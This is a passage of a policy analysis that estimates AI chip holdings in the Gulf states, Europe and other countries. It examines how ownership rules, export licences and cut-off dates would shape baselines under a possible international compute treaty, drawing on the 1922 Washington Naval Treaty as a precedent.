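Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched the AI company Humain in May 2025. Humain aims for 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) also reports a target of 1.7 gigawatts for 2027. S&P thinks Humain could reach up to 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, only 0.2 gigawatts more than the company's own target for 2027.

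TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that Humain's cloud already serves customers on Nvidia B300s and that a separate system uses AMD's MI355X. Neither announcement included the number of chips.

The next orders are small compared with the targets. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced up to 84 megawatts of computing equipment with about 27,000 GPUs, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. Installation of the first 14 megawatts, about 6,000 B300s, was due to start before the end of the year. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, those 6,000 chips equal 15,000 H100s, less than a fifth of what Oracle has on Batam.

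Humain's largest planned site is at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that builders have started on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 gigawatts. In October, Humain was still looking for a contractor for its Riyadh data centre, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

| Project | Capacity | Position in October 2026 |
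|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first stage | 200 MW | Due by the end of 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, remainder | 800 MW | Due by about 2029 |
| Rest of the UAE–US AI Campus | 4,000 MW | On paper, plan under revision |
| Microsoft and G42, through Khazna | 200 MW | First part due by the end of 2026 |
| Humain's new B300 chips | 14 MW | Installation due from late 2026 |
| Humain's later Nvidia chips | 70 MW | Due from mid-2027 |
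| Oxagon, first part | 100 MW | Under construction, due from late 2027 |
| Oxagon, remainder | 1,400 MW | On paper |
| Riyadh (Al-Saad) | 100 MW | Out to tender |

The Saudi rows may overlap, because some of Humain's new chips could go into a site listed further down. The table also omits agreements without a known site, such as a 500-megawatt partnership between Humain and xAI.

### The ranking that put the Emirates second in the world

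*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a widely copied ranking by the American data-centre company TRG Datacenters, gives very different figures. It lists the Emirates second with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, Saudi Arabia third with 7.2 million, and China seventh with 400,000. Its ten countries add up to 79 million, yet Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* put the total delivered to all the world's customers at about 15 million in late 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated 20 million for the end of that year.

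TRG took its data from 746 entries in Epoch AI's supercomputer dataset and does not say whether it excluded planned supercomputers. Its figures show that it cannot have excluded them all. It lists 188,000 AI chips in the Emirates and a total computing power of 23.1 million H100-equivalents, which would make each chip 123 times as powerful as an H100. Google's TPUv7 is only 2.3 times as powerful. The same calculation for France gives a believable 2.4. Most of the Emirati total probably comes from planned sites with an estimated computing power but no chip count.

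The power figures also suggest that most of the Emirates' capacity is not yet running. TRG puts the Emirates' data-centre capacity at 6.4 gigawatts, most of which would come from the 5-gigawatt campus. Running all year, that capacity would use 56 terawatt-hours, while Emirati data centres used 3 in 2025. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that all the world's AI chips needed a little over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

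TRG's figure for South Korea also appears to include planned capacity. TRG lists 3 gigawatts there, the size of a single Korean project that ABI Research expects to be finished in 2028. ABI Research puts the country's active AI capacity at 0.6 gigawatts.

If negotiators used the ranking to set baselines, the Emirates would start with a larger one than the seven big American owners combined, who hold 15.7 million H100-equivalents in total. If the rough estimate of 77,000 for the Emirati stock is right, the ranking overstates it by a factor of about 300.

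### How Washington has set the Gulf's supply

The Gulf states depend on American chips, so American export rules largely determine how many they can hold. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the Emirates and Saudi Arabia in the middle of three tiers, which capped each country at about 50,000 H100s. Close allies in the top tier could import chips almost freely, while China and other adversaries in the bottom tier could import almost none.

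Each vetted American cloud company could place up to 7 per cent of its total AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, and up to 25 per cent in total outside the top tier. Microsoft held 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it could have put 245,000 in the Emirates, almost five times the country's own cap. American companies would therefore have owned most of the computing power added in the Gulf.

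The Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply with it and negotiated with each government instead. In May 2025, Reuters reported on a draft agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would have received a fifth of them and American companies the rest. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, G42's share would have been equivalent to 250,000 H100s a year and the American companies' share to 1 million.

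The first licences for the Gulf companies themselves were much smaller. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or about 87,500 H100-equivalents. A licence is only permission to buy, so a treaty that used these amounts as a baseline would credit each company with chips it might not have received.

The Commerce Department then relaxed the rules for the Emirates alone. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), in force since July, advanced AI chips for the country still need a licence unless they go to approved recipients. Emirati government agencies qualify, but state-owned companies do not automatically. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists the approved companies as G42, its subsidiary Core42, and the American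 companies Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" or apply successfully to stay on the list. The American companies have no such deadline. In return for access to chips, the Emirates promised to match their investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*.

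Everyone who uses the chips must also be on the list. If renting computing time counts as using the chips, G42 would need a licence to serve Anthropic, which is not on the list. Unlike the 2025 draft, the rule does not reserve a fixed share of Emirati capacity for American companies, but it gives them a more secure right to that capacity than it gives the UAE's own AI company.

### Who owns and uses the Gulf's capacity

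Gulf investors generally own the buildings, but the chips inside often belong to someone else. G42 and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX own Khazna, and the developer DataVolt will own and run the Oxagon site. Microsoft has its own chips in the Emirates. At Oxagon, the Dutch-based cloud company Nebius expects to install Nvidia equipment for its customers around the world, and it has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 of the site's first 100 megawatts.

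The main users will also be foreign. OpenAI is the obvious user of Stargate UAE, although it is not clear which partners will own the chips. Humain has set aside 50 of its 84 new megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That is a commercial arrangement, but its effect resembles that of the 2025 draft, since about 60 per cent of the capacity would go to an American company.

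### Which baseline rules would suit the Gulf

The Gulf states would do best if a treaty counted chips by location. The Emirates could then declare Microsoft's chips and all of Stargate UAE, whoever owned or used them. With the first 200 megawatts running, their baseline would rise from about 77,000 H100-equivalents to 250,000. A count by user would assign most of the new chips to the United States, because OpenAI would be using them.

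Counting chips by the owner's headquarters could also remove G42's chips from the Emirates' total. G42 may become an American company to keep its access to American chips after April 2027. Its chips would then count as American, even if they never left Abu Dhabi. Unless the US government extended G42's approval, Abu Dhabi would have to choose between getting more chips and counting G42's chips in its national baseline.

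Gulf governments might prefer a rule that allocated capacity by investment stake. Alexander notes that MGX and Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund belong to a group that bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator with 5 gigawatts of capacity. But Aligned's tenants may well own the chips in its buildings, and the US government would be unlikely to agree to count chips in Texas or Virginia as Emirati.

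A treaty that capped the total electricity a site could draw would put Gulf states at a disadvantage because they use more of it for cooling. At the regional average, a site drawing 100 megawatts has 56 left for computing, compared with 65 at the world average that Alexander cites. A cap on computing power would avoid this.

An early cut-off date would hurt both states badly. If the Emirates had a quota of 77,000 H100-equivalents and could expand it by 10 per cent a year, they could add 7,700 in the first year. Those chips would use about 9 megawatts, while the first stage of Stargate UAE alone is 200 megawatts. The owners would have to leave most of that stage switched off or shut down other Emirati sites. S&P expects most Saudi capacity to come only later in the decade, so Saudi Arabia would be in a worse position.

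MIRI's draft would be better for the Gulf states, since it sets no national quotas and lets the market allocate new chips. According to Alexander, Gulf sovereign wealth funds manage over $5 trillion, and a gigawatt of AI capacity costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more. The Gulf states could outbid most others for a limited supply. Under fixed quotas, their money would help only if states could sell their entitlements to one another.

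## What Europe and other American allies hold

Europe has roughly 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, about five times as much as the Middle East. American companies own some of the chips in Europe. If a treaty counted chips by the location of the owner's headquarters, Europe's baseline would shrink, though public data don't show by how much.

### Europe's installed stock

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's AI future, assumes that Europe's share is roughly 5 per cent, down from the 6 or 7 per cent that analysts reported for early 2025. The project also keeps a database of known and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. It forecasts that their combined capacity will reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031.

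The share and the database don't quite agree. Europe 2031 puts world capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and current growth at about 2.2 times a year:

- 5% × 30 GW = 1.5 GW in Europe at the start of 2026
- 30 GW × 2.2 = 66 GW in the world at the end of 2026
- 2 GW ÷ 66 GW = 3%

Either Europe's share fell from 5 to 3 per cent during 2026, or the database is incomplete. Europe 2031 says it may have missed some sites, and it leaves out ordinary cloud data centres, which it says probably hold few AI chips. ABI Research's broader count of 3.5 gigawatts would be a little over 5 per cent of the 66 gigawatts.

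If Europe holds 5 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, it has 1 million, about as many as Oracle owned and about level with China. At 3 per cent, it has 600,000. Europe 2031 puts China's share higher in gigawatts, at 11.5 per cent, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work. ABI Research's figures contradict this and put Europe slightly ahead of China.

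*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, finds that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana. The five largest American sites in Epoch AI's database average about 0.9 gigawatts. If New Carlisle is about that size, more than half of Europe 2031's 2 gigawatts is probably in smaller sites or in ones due to open in the second half of 2026.

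Phillips-Robins and colleagues blame slow construction. In June 2025, Stargate Abilene received its first Nvidia chips, and the European Commission received 76 non-binding proposals for large AI data centres. By December, Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for bids. In the Carnegie financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Germany has the longest timelines of the ten countries in the model and comes last in the ranking.

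### Who owns the chips in Europe

Publicly funded chips are the easiest to count. The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). Its *AI Factories Update* (2026) lists 30,324 GPUs in operating systems in January 2026 and another 27,104 on the way. The operating GPUs include Nvidia A100s and AMD MI250Xs, which are slower than the H100. Even if every chip in both groups matched an H100, the total would be about 57,000, less than 6 per cent of Europe's estimated million.

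More public chips are coming through the "AI factories", supercomputer centres that also help companies and researchers build AI models. EuroHPC JU counts 19 of them in 16 countries, with an investment of €2.6 billion. In January, most were still buying or preparing their new machines. According to June slides from EU Space (2026), the centres would open gradually during the year.

Holdings of European companies are harder to estimate. Epoch AI does not track Mistral, the French AI developer, or the Dutch-based Nebius by name, but includes both among its "other owners". Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that CoreWeave is larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined. CoreWeave had an obvious interest in quoting the estimate, but if it is right, Nebius and the other European neoclouds in that group, even counting their chips outside Europe, together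 own fewer than CoreWeave's 852,000 H100-equivalents.

American hyperscalers own much of the rest, but no public count shows how much. Europe 2031's forecast doesn't divide capacity by owner either. It calls France, Norway and Germany the largest future "compute owners", although its database lists only each data centre's country.

### What the gigafactory programme has built

The EU plans to catch up mainly through AI gigafactories, which would be larger than its AI factories and led by private companies. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes a tender under which consortia would build and operate up to seven. EuroHPC JU and the participating governments would buy computing time from them, giving each consortium a guaranteed customer. Eighteen EU members have signed up to buy this time jointly, according to The Brussels Times' *EU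 unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

The tender has two lots, with two phases of EU money for each project:

- Lot 1: 4 projects × (€100 million + €400 million) = €2 billion
- Lot 2: 3 projects × (€200 million + €800 million) = €3 billion

Participating governments are to match the EU's €5 billion, and the Commission hopes for at least another €20 billion from private investors. Only €1 billion of the EU money is for the first phase. Most of the public funding is to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

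ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* describes the minimum sizes. By the second phase, a Lot 1 site must have three times as many advanced AI processors as Europe's most powerful AI factory, and a Lot 2 site four times as many. EuroHPC JU expects the largest AI factories to have about 25,000 processors each. On that basis, seven gigafactories would need at least:

4 × 75,000 + 3 × 100,000 = 600,000 processors

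If each chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the total is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of what Google owned at the end of 2025. RCR Wireless' *Europe sees huge interests in AI gigafactories* (2025) reports that the companies behind the 76 early proposals expected to buy more, at least 3 million processors in total.

By November 2026, the programme had not selected a consortium or built a site. Bids were originally due on 12 November. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reports that nobody had submitted one three weeks before that date, and the Commission extended the deadline to 3 December. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) then extended the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 because some governments had not finished their budget procedures. El Derecho's *Bruselas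 amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the Lot 2 deadline also moved again, to 30 December.

The Commission still expects to choose the winning gigafactory bids in early 2027. The winners would have up to 18 months after signing to start operating, so the first site may not open until the second half of 2028. A baseline that counted only the chips running before then would include none from the gigafactories.

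A gigafactory's ownership will depend on its consortium. The Spanish group that plans to bid consists of the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, ACS, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing. Its chips would count as Spanish whether a treaty went by location or by ownership, even if Nvidia made them. The early proposals also involved technology companies and investors from outside Europe. If a consortium had American shareholders, a treaty would need a rule for dividing its chips between countries.

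### Europe's baseline with and without American-owned chips

The table starts from 1 million H100-equivalents in Europe and assumes that European and American companies own all of them. The American shares are only illustrative.

| American-owned share of the chips in Europe | Baseline by location | Baseline by owner's headquarters | Owner baseline as share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 million | 750,000 | 3.75% |
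| 50% | 1 million | 500,000 | 2.5% |
| 75% | 1 million | 250,000 | 1.25% |

European-owned chips elsewhere would raise the figures in the third column. Nebius, for example, may take 50 megawatts at Oxagon in Saudi Arabia. At 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt, that would add about 43,000 H100-equivalents to the Dutch baseline under an ownership rule and nothing under a location rule.

France has the most at stake in the long run. Europe 2031 forecasts that it will host 37 per cent of Europe's AI capacity in 2031, or about 7.8 gigawatts. If American companies owned half of that, an ownership rule would credit France and the United States with 3.9 gigawatts each. Each share would be almost twice what Europe 2031 forecasts for the whole continent at the end of 2026.

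The result also depends on who signs the treaty. Europe 2031's figures include Norway and the United Kingdom, which are outside the EU. Much of today's European capacity is in the Nordic countries, so an EU baseline without Norway could be noticeably smaller.

European governments would have a good argument against any freeze based on current holdings, because Europe produces about 25 per cent of the world's GDP. Quotas in proportion to GDP would give it 5 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents, five times its estimated stock. Europe 2031 sketches a more modest goal of a 15 per cent share by 2031, with most of the gain taken from the American share. The plan includes persuading American AI companies to build data centres in Europe, which would raise Europe's baseline only if the treaty counted chips by location.

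### Nvidia's "sovereign AI" customers

Nvidia made 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025 from what it calls "sovereign AI". Epoch AI describes this as a marketing term without a clear definition, but in practice it covers data centres meant to strengthen the AI industry or the independence of a country other than the United States. Governments promote the projects, but companies generally own them, and many of the owners are neoclouds based outside the United States. Nvidia has said most of the demand comes from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

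Epoch AI thinks these sales overlap little, if at all, with the hyperscalers' foreign data centres. Under an ownership rule, most of the chips would therefore count towards the baselines of American allies and partners. Their number can be estimated from Oracle's purchases. Epoch AI calculates that Oracle's 7 to 8 per cent share of Nvidia's sales came to just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025:

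- 500,000 ÷ 7.5% = about 6.7 million H100-equivalents sold to all customers
- 6.7 million × 15% = about 1 million sold to sovereign AI customers

The true number is probably a little lower, because these customers pay more per chip than hyperscalers do. Even so, in nine months they bought about as much computing power as Europe 2031's 5 per cent share implies the whole continent has. Some of the chips went to customers in Canada and Singapore, and others were presumably not yet installed in a data centre. Nvidia also lists the countries where its customers are based, which may not be where the chips run. If French, Dutch and British companies bought half of the million, these purchases alone would give Europe 500,000 units under an ownership rule, the same as in the middle row of the table.

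Almost all of these holdings are recent. After Nvidia's steep growth in 2025, its sovereign AI revenue more than tripled, presumably over a year, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*, which covers the quarter to October 2026. If a company bought 10,000 chips in one year and 30,000 in the next, a cut-off date between the two would set its baseline at 10,000, a quarter of its stock at the end of the second year.

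The hyperscalers' chip holdings are also recent, but other customers' purchases are now growing faster. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industry and other businesses rose by 195 per cent in the year to October 2026, compared with 71 per cent for hyperscalers. These customers' share of data-centre revenue therefore rose from about 31 to 44 per cent. The category includes American neoclouds such as CoreWeave, so only part of the shift benefits other countries.

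### Japan, South Korea, Canada, India and the United Kingdom

American allies and partners outside the EU probably have small stocks. According to March 2025 figures from Pilz and colleagues, 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States and China. The Carnegie paper puts the EU's share at less than 5 per cent, which leaves a little over 5 per cent for all other countries, including the Gulf states.

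Europe 2031 groups Japan, South Korea, Canada and India under "rest of the world" and does not estimate what each has installed. The table's last column shows the projects Europe 2031 lists.

| Country | Installed AI capacity | Main owners | Large projects announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | No separate figure | Unclear | Sites of several hundred megawatts |
| South Korea | 0.6 GW (ABI Research), but no major known site (Carnegie) | Unclear | 3 GW and 1 GW |
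| Canada | No separate figure | Includes Nvidia's sovereign AI customers | 2.4 GW and 1.2 GW |
| India | No separate figure | Unclear | 3 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW |
| United Kingdom | Part of Europe's 2 GW | Includes Nvidia's sovereign AI customers | More than 500 MW by 2031 |

The gigawatt-scale projects in India, South Korea and Canada total 12.6 gigawatts, more than six times the capacity Europe 2031 forecasts for all of Europe at the end of 2026. Like the Gulf's plans, they would not count toward a baseline of running chips.

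Outsiders know little about the AI chips held even in a rich, open country like South Korea. ABI Research puts the country's AI capacity at 0.6 gigawatts, which would hold about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the world average of about 670 per megawatt. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find no major publicly known cluster operating in South Korea, Italy or Australia. Both could be right if the Korean chips are spread over many small sites, but ABI Research's figure is probably too high because it defines AI capacity broadly. A register like the one in MIRI's draft would settle the question.

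## How the cut-off date and unfinished data centres change the shares

The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, from about 6.7 million to 20 million H100-equivalents. A baseline measured at the end of 2024 would leave out two-thirds of what companies owned a year later. An early date would benefit China, whose share has fallen since 2023, and hurt xAI, which owned almost no chips before August 2024.

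### How the share changes with the date

A party's share after a period of growth is a weighted average:

new share = (old stock × old share + additions × share of additions) / (old stock + additions)

The more the stock grows, the more each party's share depends on who bought the new chips. In 2025 the additions were twice the old stock, so a party's share of that year's sales counted twice as much towards its new total share as its share of the old stock did.

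Epoch AI estimates that additions in 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024. Working backwards from 20 million:

- Additions in 2025: 20 − 6.7 = 13.3 million
- Additions in 2024: 13.3 ÷ 2.7 = about 5 million
- Stock at the end of 2023: 6.7 − 5 = about 1.7 million

The last figure is rough because it is based on the stock growing exactly threefold in 2025. If the stock grew 2.9-fold, the 2023 stock was 2.0 million; if it grew 3.1-fold, the 2023 stock was 1.4 million.

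To raise their share from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, the five hyperscalers must have bought about 72 per cent of the additions. If they bought that share in both years, and 63 per cent also held at the end of 2023, the formula gives:

- End of 2024: (1.7 × 63% + 5 × 72%) / 6.7 = 70%
- End of 2025: (6.7 × 70% + 13.3 × 72%) / 20 = 71%

China's share, by contrast, fell. Zakaria counts 217,000 H100-equivalents in Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought before the October 2023 controls, or 13 per cent of the world total of 1.7 million. Legal imports and Huawei's chips made up only 5.5 per cent at the end of 2025. The 2023 share could be anywhere from 11 to 16 per cent because the world total is uncertain, but Epoch AI also finds that China's share has fallen over time.

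| Cut-off date | World stock | Five hyperscalers | Chinese companies | CoreWeave | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.7 million | 63% | 13% | 3.1% | about 0 |
| End of 2024 | 6.7 million | 70% | 7% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 71% | 5.5% | 4.3% | 2.8% |

The 7 per cent figure for China is based on the assumption that China bought the same share of the additions in both years. The Chinese column leaves out smuggled chips and chips from the smaller Chinese makers.

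A later date would probably reduce China's share further. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth of quarterly sales at about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, companies would add 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing the world's stock to 53 million. China would get about 1 million of the added units, from Huawei's expected output and the H200-generation chips that Nvidia shipped before it stopped, and would hold 4 per cent of the stock at the end of the year. The world would add an average of 2.8 million units a month, more than twice what China held at the start of the year. Each month spent negotiating the date would therefore reduce China's share, unless the negotiators chose a date in the past.

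### CoreWeave and xAI as latecomers

CoreWeave had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022, 53,000 a year later and 250,000 at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company had about 520,000 at the end of 2025, equivalent to 852,000 H100s. If a treaty let it keep only the computing power it owned at the end of 2023, CoreWeave would have to switch off about 94 per cent of its fleet.

Other companies would be in much the same position. The world had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, so a freeze at that level would shut down more than 90 per cent of the chips that existed two years later. Negotiators who wanted an early date without such a deep cut could base each company's share on its holdings at the old date and set the total at a recent one. CoreWeave's 3.1 per cent of 20 million would then be 620,000 units, so it would have to give up a little over a quarter of its fleet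 instead of nearly all of it.

xAI would do much worse, because it would get 0 per cent of any total. Its first large data centre, Colossus 1, started up in August 2024 and had reached 100,000 H100-equivalents by early September, according to Epoch AI. Before that, it rented chips from Oracle. Under an end-of-2023 baseline, it would have to buy or rent entitlement for every chip it owns.

The choice of quarter matters too. CoreWeave's power capacity for computing rose from 360 megawatts at the end of 2024 to 590 in September 2025 and 850 in December. More than half of the year's growth came in the last three months. A cut-off on 30 September would have missed almost a third of the capacity CoreWeave had at the end of the year.

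### Chips in warehouses and in transit

At any cut-off date, a large amount of computing power is between the factory and a working data centre. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30 per cent of its recent quarterly sales. Epoch AI's ownership figures exclude unsold inventory. The dollar value is a poor guide to the number of chips, because companies value inventory at cost and include parts and half-finished products.

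If unsold chips counted for the vendor, Nvidia would get a baseline even though it doesn't run its own chips on a large scale. It could then sell the entitlement with the chip, probably at a high price. Under a location rule, unsold chips would count for the state where they were stored. Taiwan could benefit, since contractors there make most of the chips.

The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would probably put these chips in the register, because it covers chips that are located together even if no one has switched them on. The draft also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, so inspectors could follow a shipment in transit on the cut-off date. Negotiators would still have to decide whether the sender or the buyer should declare the shipment.

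If chips take three to six months to go from sale to use, 4 to 8 million of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. Excluding these chips would not change the shares if every owner had the same delay and grew at the same pace. In practice, it would help companies that install chips quickly. CoreWeave cut its typical delay from about three months in early 2025 to five weeks at the end of the year. If the usual delay is three months, 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide. CoreWeave had 781,000 of them, or 4.9 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent of the chips sold.

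### Chips without power

CoreWeave's other 71,000 H100-equivalents were waiting for power due in early 2026. Epoch AI puts this inventory at 79,000 GPUs, but its own totals of 497,000 GPUs running and 520,000 owned differ by only 23,000. The 79,000 figure makes more sense as an approximate count of H100-equivalents.

Counting unpowered chips would benefit companies whose data centres are waiting for a grid connection, and states with too little electricity to run all their chips. Including these chips would be practical because an inspector can count a chip and read its serial number whether or not it is on. If only running chips counted, owners could connect a few racks to temporary generators for the day of the count, or move power from one hall to another as inspectors moved around.

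### Licensed and ordered chips

IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the American rule of January 2026 could allow sales of up to one million chips to China. Counting the 879,000 that Washington had approved by May would raise China's baseline from 1.3 million to almost 2.2 million, even though few of them had arrived.

The Gulf states would also benefit, through the licences granted to G42 and Humain. American companies don't need an export licence for chips they install at home, so a rule that counted licences alone would help only importers. The United States would surely ask for domestic orders to count too. Anthropic's order for TPUs, equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s, is larger than all of China's approved H200s.

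The American government also controls licences, and could let them expire or refuse new ones just before the cut-off date if the treaty counted them. China would probably want to count signed purchase contracts instead, but a buyer and a friendly supplier could sign a contract for any number of chips and cancel it after the count.

### Announced data centres

Counting announced data centres would greatly increase some countries' shares. Europe 2031 lists gigawatt-scale projects in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, totalling almost 24 gigawatts. At 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt, these projects would hold about 21 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the whole world had at the end of 2025.

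American companies have plans on the same scale. OpenAI alone expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 gigawatts, it is half the combined total of the six countries' projects.

China could lose out simply because outsiders know little about its plans. The Federal Reserve (2026) left China out of its chart of planned AI clusters up to 2030 because it lacked information. The chart also uses 2030 as the completion year for some projects that don't state one. Beijing could respond by publishing a long list of projects, and other governments would do the same, because announcing a data centre costs almost nothing.

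A stricter rule could count only projects with a building permit, a grid connection and paid-for chips. Public lists would not be enough to apply it, because chips between announcement and deployment rarely appear in the news. Air Street Press sorts GPUs into deployed, installing and announced, and among Nvidia chips of the H100's generation it finds 460,904 deployed and 1,328 installing. Companies had mostly finished installing that generation, but the installing figure still seems too low given the estimate that at least a fifth of all computing power sold was not yet running.

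### What the four largest spenders plan to add

Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 per cent from 2025. Oracle's site on Batam cost an estimated $2.7 billion for 84,000 H100-equivalents, or about $32,000 each. At that price, $725 billion would buy around 22 million H100-equivalents, more than the entire stock at the end of 2025.

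The true number is uncertain. Amazon spends part of its budget on warehouses for its retail business, and all four companies buy land and buildings for data centres that will open later. But Google and Amazon pay less for computing power from their own chips than they would at Nvidia's prices.

A cut-off in the middle of this building programme would leave the companies with expensive data centres that they could not fill with chips. They are less able to absorb such a loss than before. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at the four companies and Oracle was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. The companies and their lenders would have a strong reason to lobby for a late date or for a rule that counted data centres under construction.

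### The rush before an announced date

Suppose governments had announced in early 2025 that they would count chips on 31 December and turn the result into permanent quotas. Each chip a company bought by then would have given it a lasting right to own and replace that chip. Companies would have bought chips sooner, even if they had nowhere to plug them in.

CoreWeave could have roughly doubled its baseline by buying all its chips for 2026 by December 2025. It planned to add about 850 megawatts during 2026, enough for about 376,000 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, or 940,000 H100-equivalents. Buying them by December would have meant spending $11 billion to $15 billion early. CoreWeave normally buys chips only a few weeks before it needs them, because a GPU that costs $30,000 to $40,000 earns nothing in storage.

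Buyers could not all stock up on chips before the cut-off date, because chip factories cannot expand much within a year. The rush would mostly raise prices and move chips to the buyers with the most money. Owners would also keep worn-out chips that they would otherwise scrap.

MIRI's draft contains such a window, because the registers are due 120 days after the treaty enters into force. At the average pace of 2026, companies would add about 11 million H100-equivalents in that time. The draft doesn't turn the registers into quotas, so companies would have little reason to rush unless they expected a later agreement to do so.

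A past cut-off date is the simplest defence against anyone buying chips to raise their share. Inspectors could reconstruct many of the old holdings from vendors' invoices, but they could not check which chips had been in use. A past date would disadvantage holders that have grown since. If the treaty applied the shares from the end of 2024 to a total of 20 million units, xAI would get about 300,000 and have to give up 250,000. Chinese companies would get 1.4 million, 300,000 more than their legal holdings at the end of 2025, excluding chips from smaller makers.

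Averaging over several years would reduce both effects, but negotiators would have to average each year's percentage shares. If they averaged holdings, the last year would largely determine the result, because it provides 20 million of the 28.4 million units in the three year-end totals. Averaging the percentages gives China 8.5 per cent and CoreWeave 3.7 per cent. A company that raised its share by three points in a last-minute rush would add only one point to its baseline.

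The parties could also limit how many chips each owner adds between the announcement and the count. This would be fairly easy to enforce because only a handful of companies sell AI chips in large numbers. But if the limit were the same percentage for every owner, the shares would stay as they were on the day it began. The limit would then work like a cut-off date, and companies would rush to buy before that day if they heard about it in advance.

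### The Washington Naval Treaty

The closest precedent is the naval treaty that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed in Washington on 6 February 1922. It limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in ratios based largely on the countries' existing fleets.

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 with a detailed plan. The powers would abandon all their building programmes and scrap some older ships. They would use existing strength, measured in tons, as the guide to future limits. Hughes told the delegates how much each of the three largest navies should give up.

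| | To be scrapped under Hughes's plan (tons) | Ceiling he proposed | Ceiling in the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 845,740 | 500,000 | 525,000 |
| British Empire | 583,375 | 500,000 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 448,928 | 300,000 | 315,000 |

Hughes's plan avoided a rush to build because he gave the other navies no warning and proposed to stop work at once. But the powers still had to agree on what "existing strength" meant. The United States had 15 capital ships under construction, which would have totalled 618,000 tons when finished. The American delegation counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work done. Japan's naval experts wanted to count only ships that could fight, and asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60.

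The ratio came from bargaining as much as from counting ships. Japan accepted 60 per cent in December, and in return the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Herbert Yardley, who ran the American code-breaking office, later wrote in *The American Black Chamber* (1931) that his staff had read Japan's telegrams and knew it would settle for this figure.

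The other dispute was about the battleship *Mutsu*. Japan had commissioned her on 24 October 1921, nineteen days before the conference opened, but Hughes had listed her among the unfinished ships to be scrapped. The Japanese delegates insisted that she was complete. She was also popular in Japan, where schoolchildren had reportedly given money to help build her.

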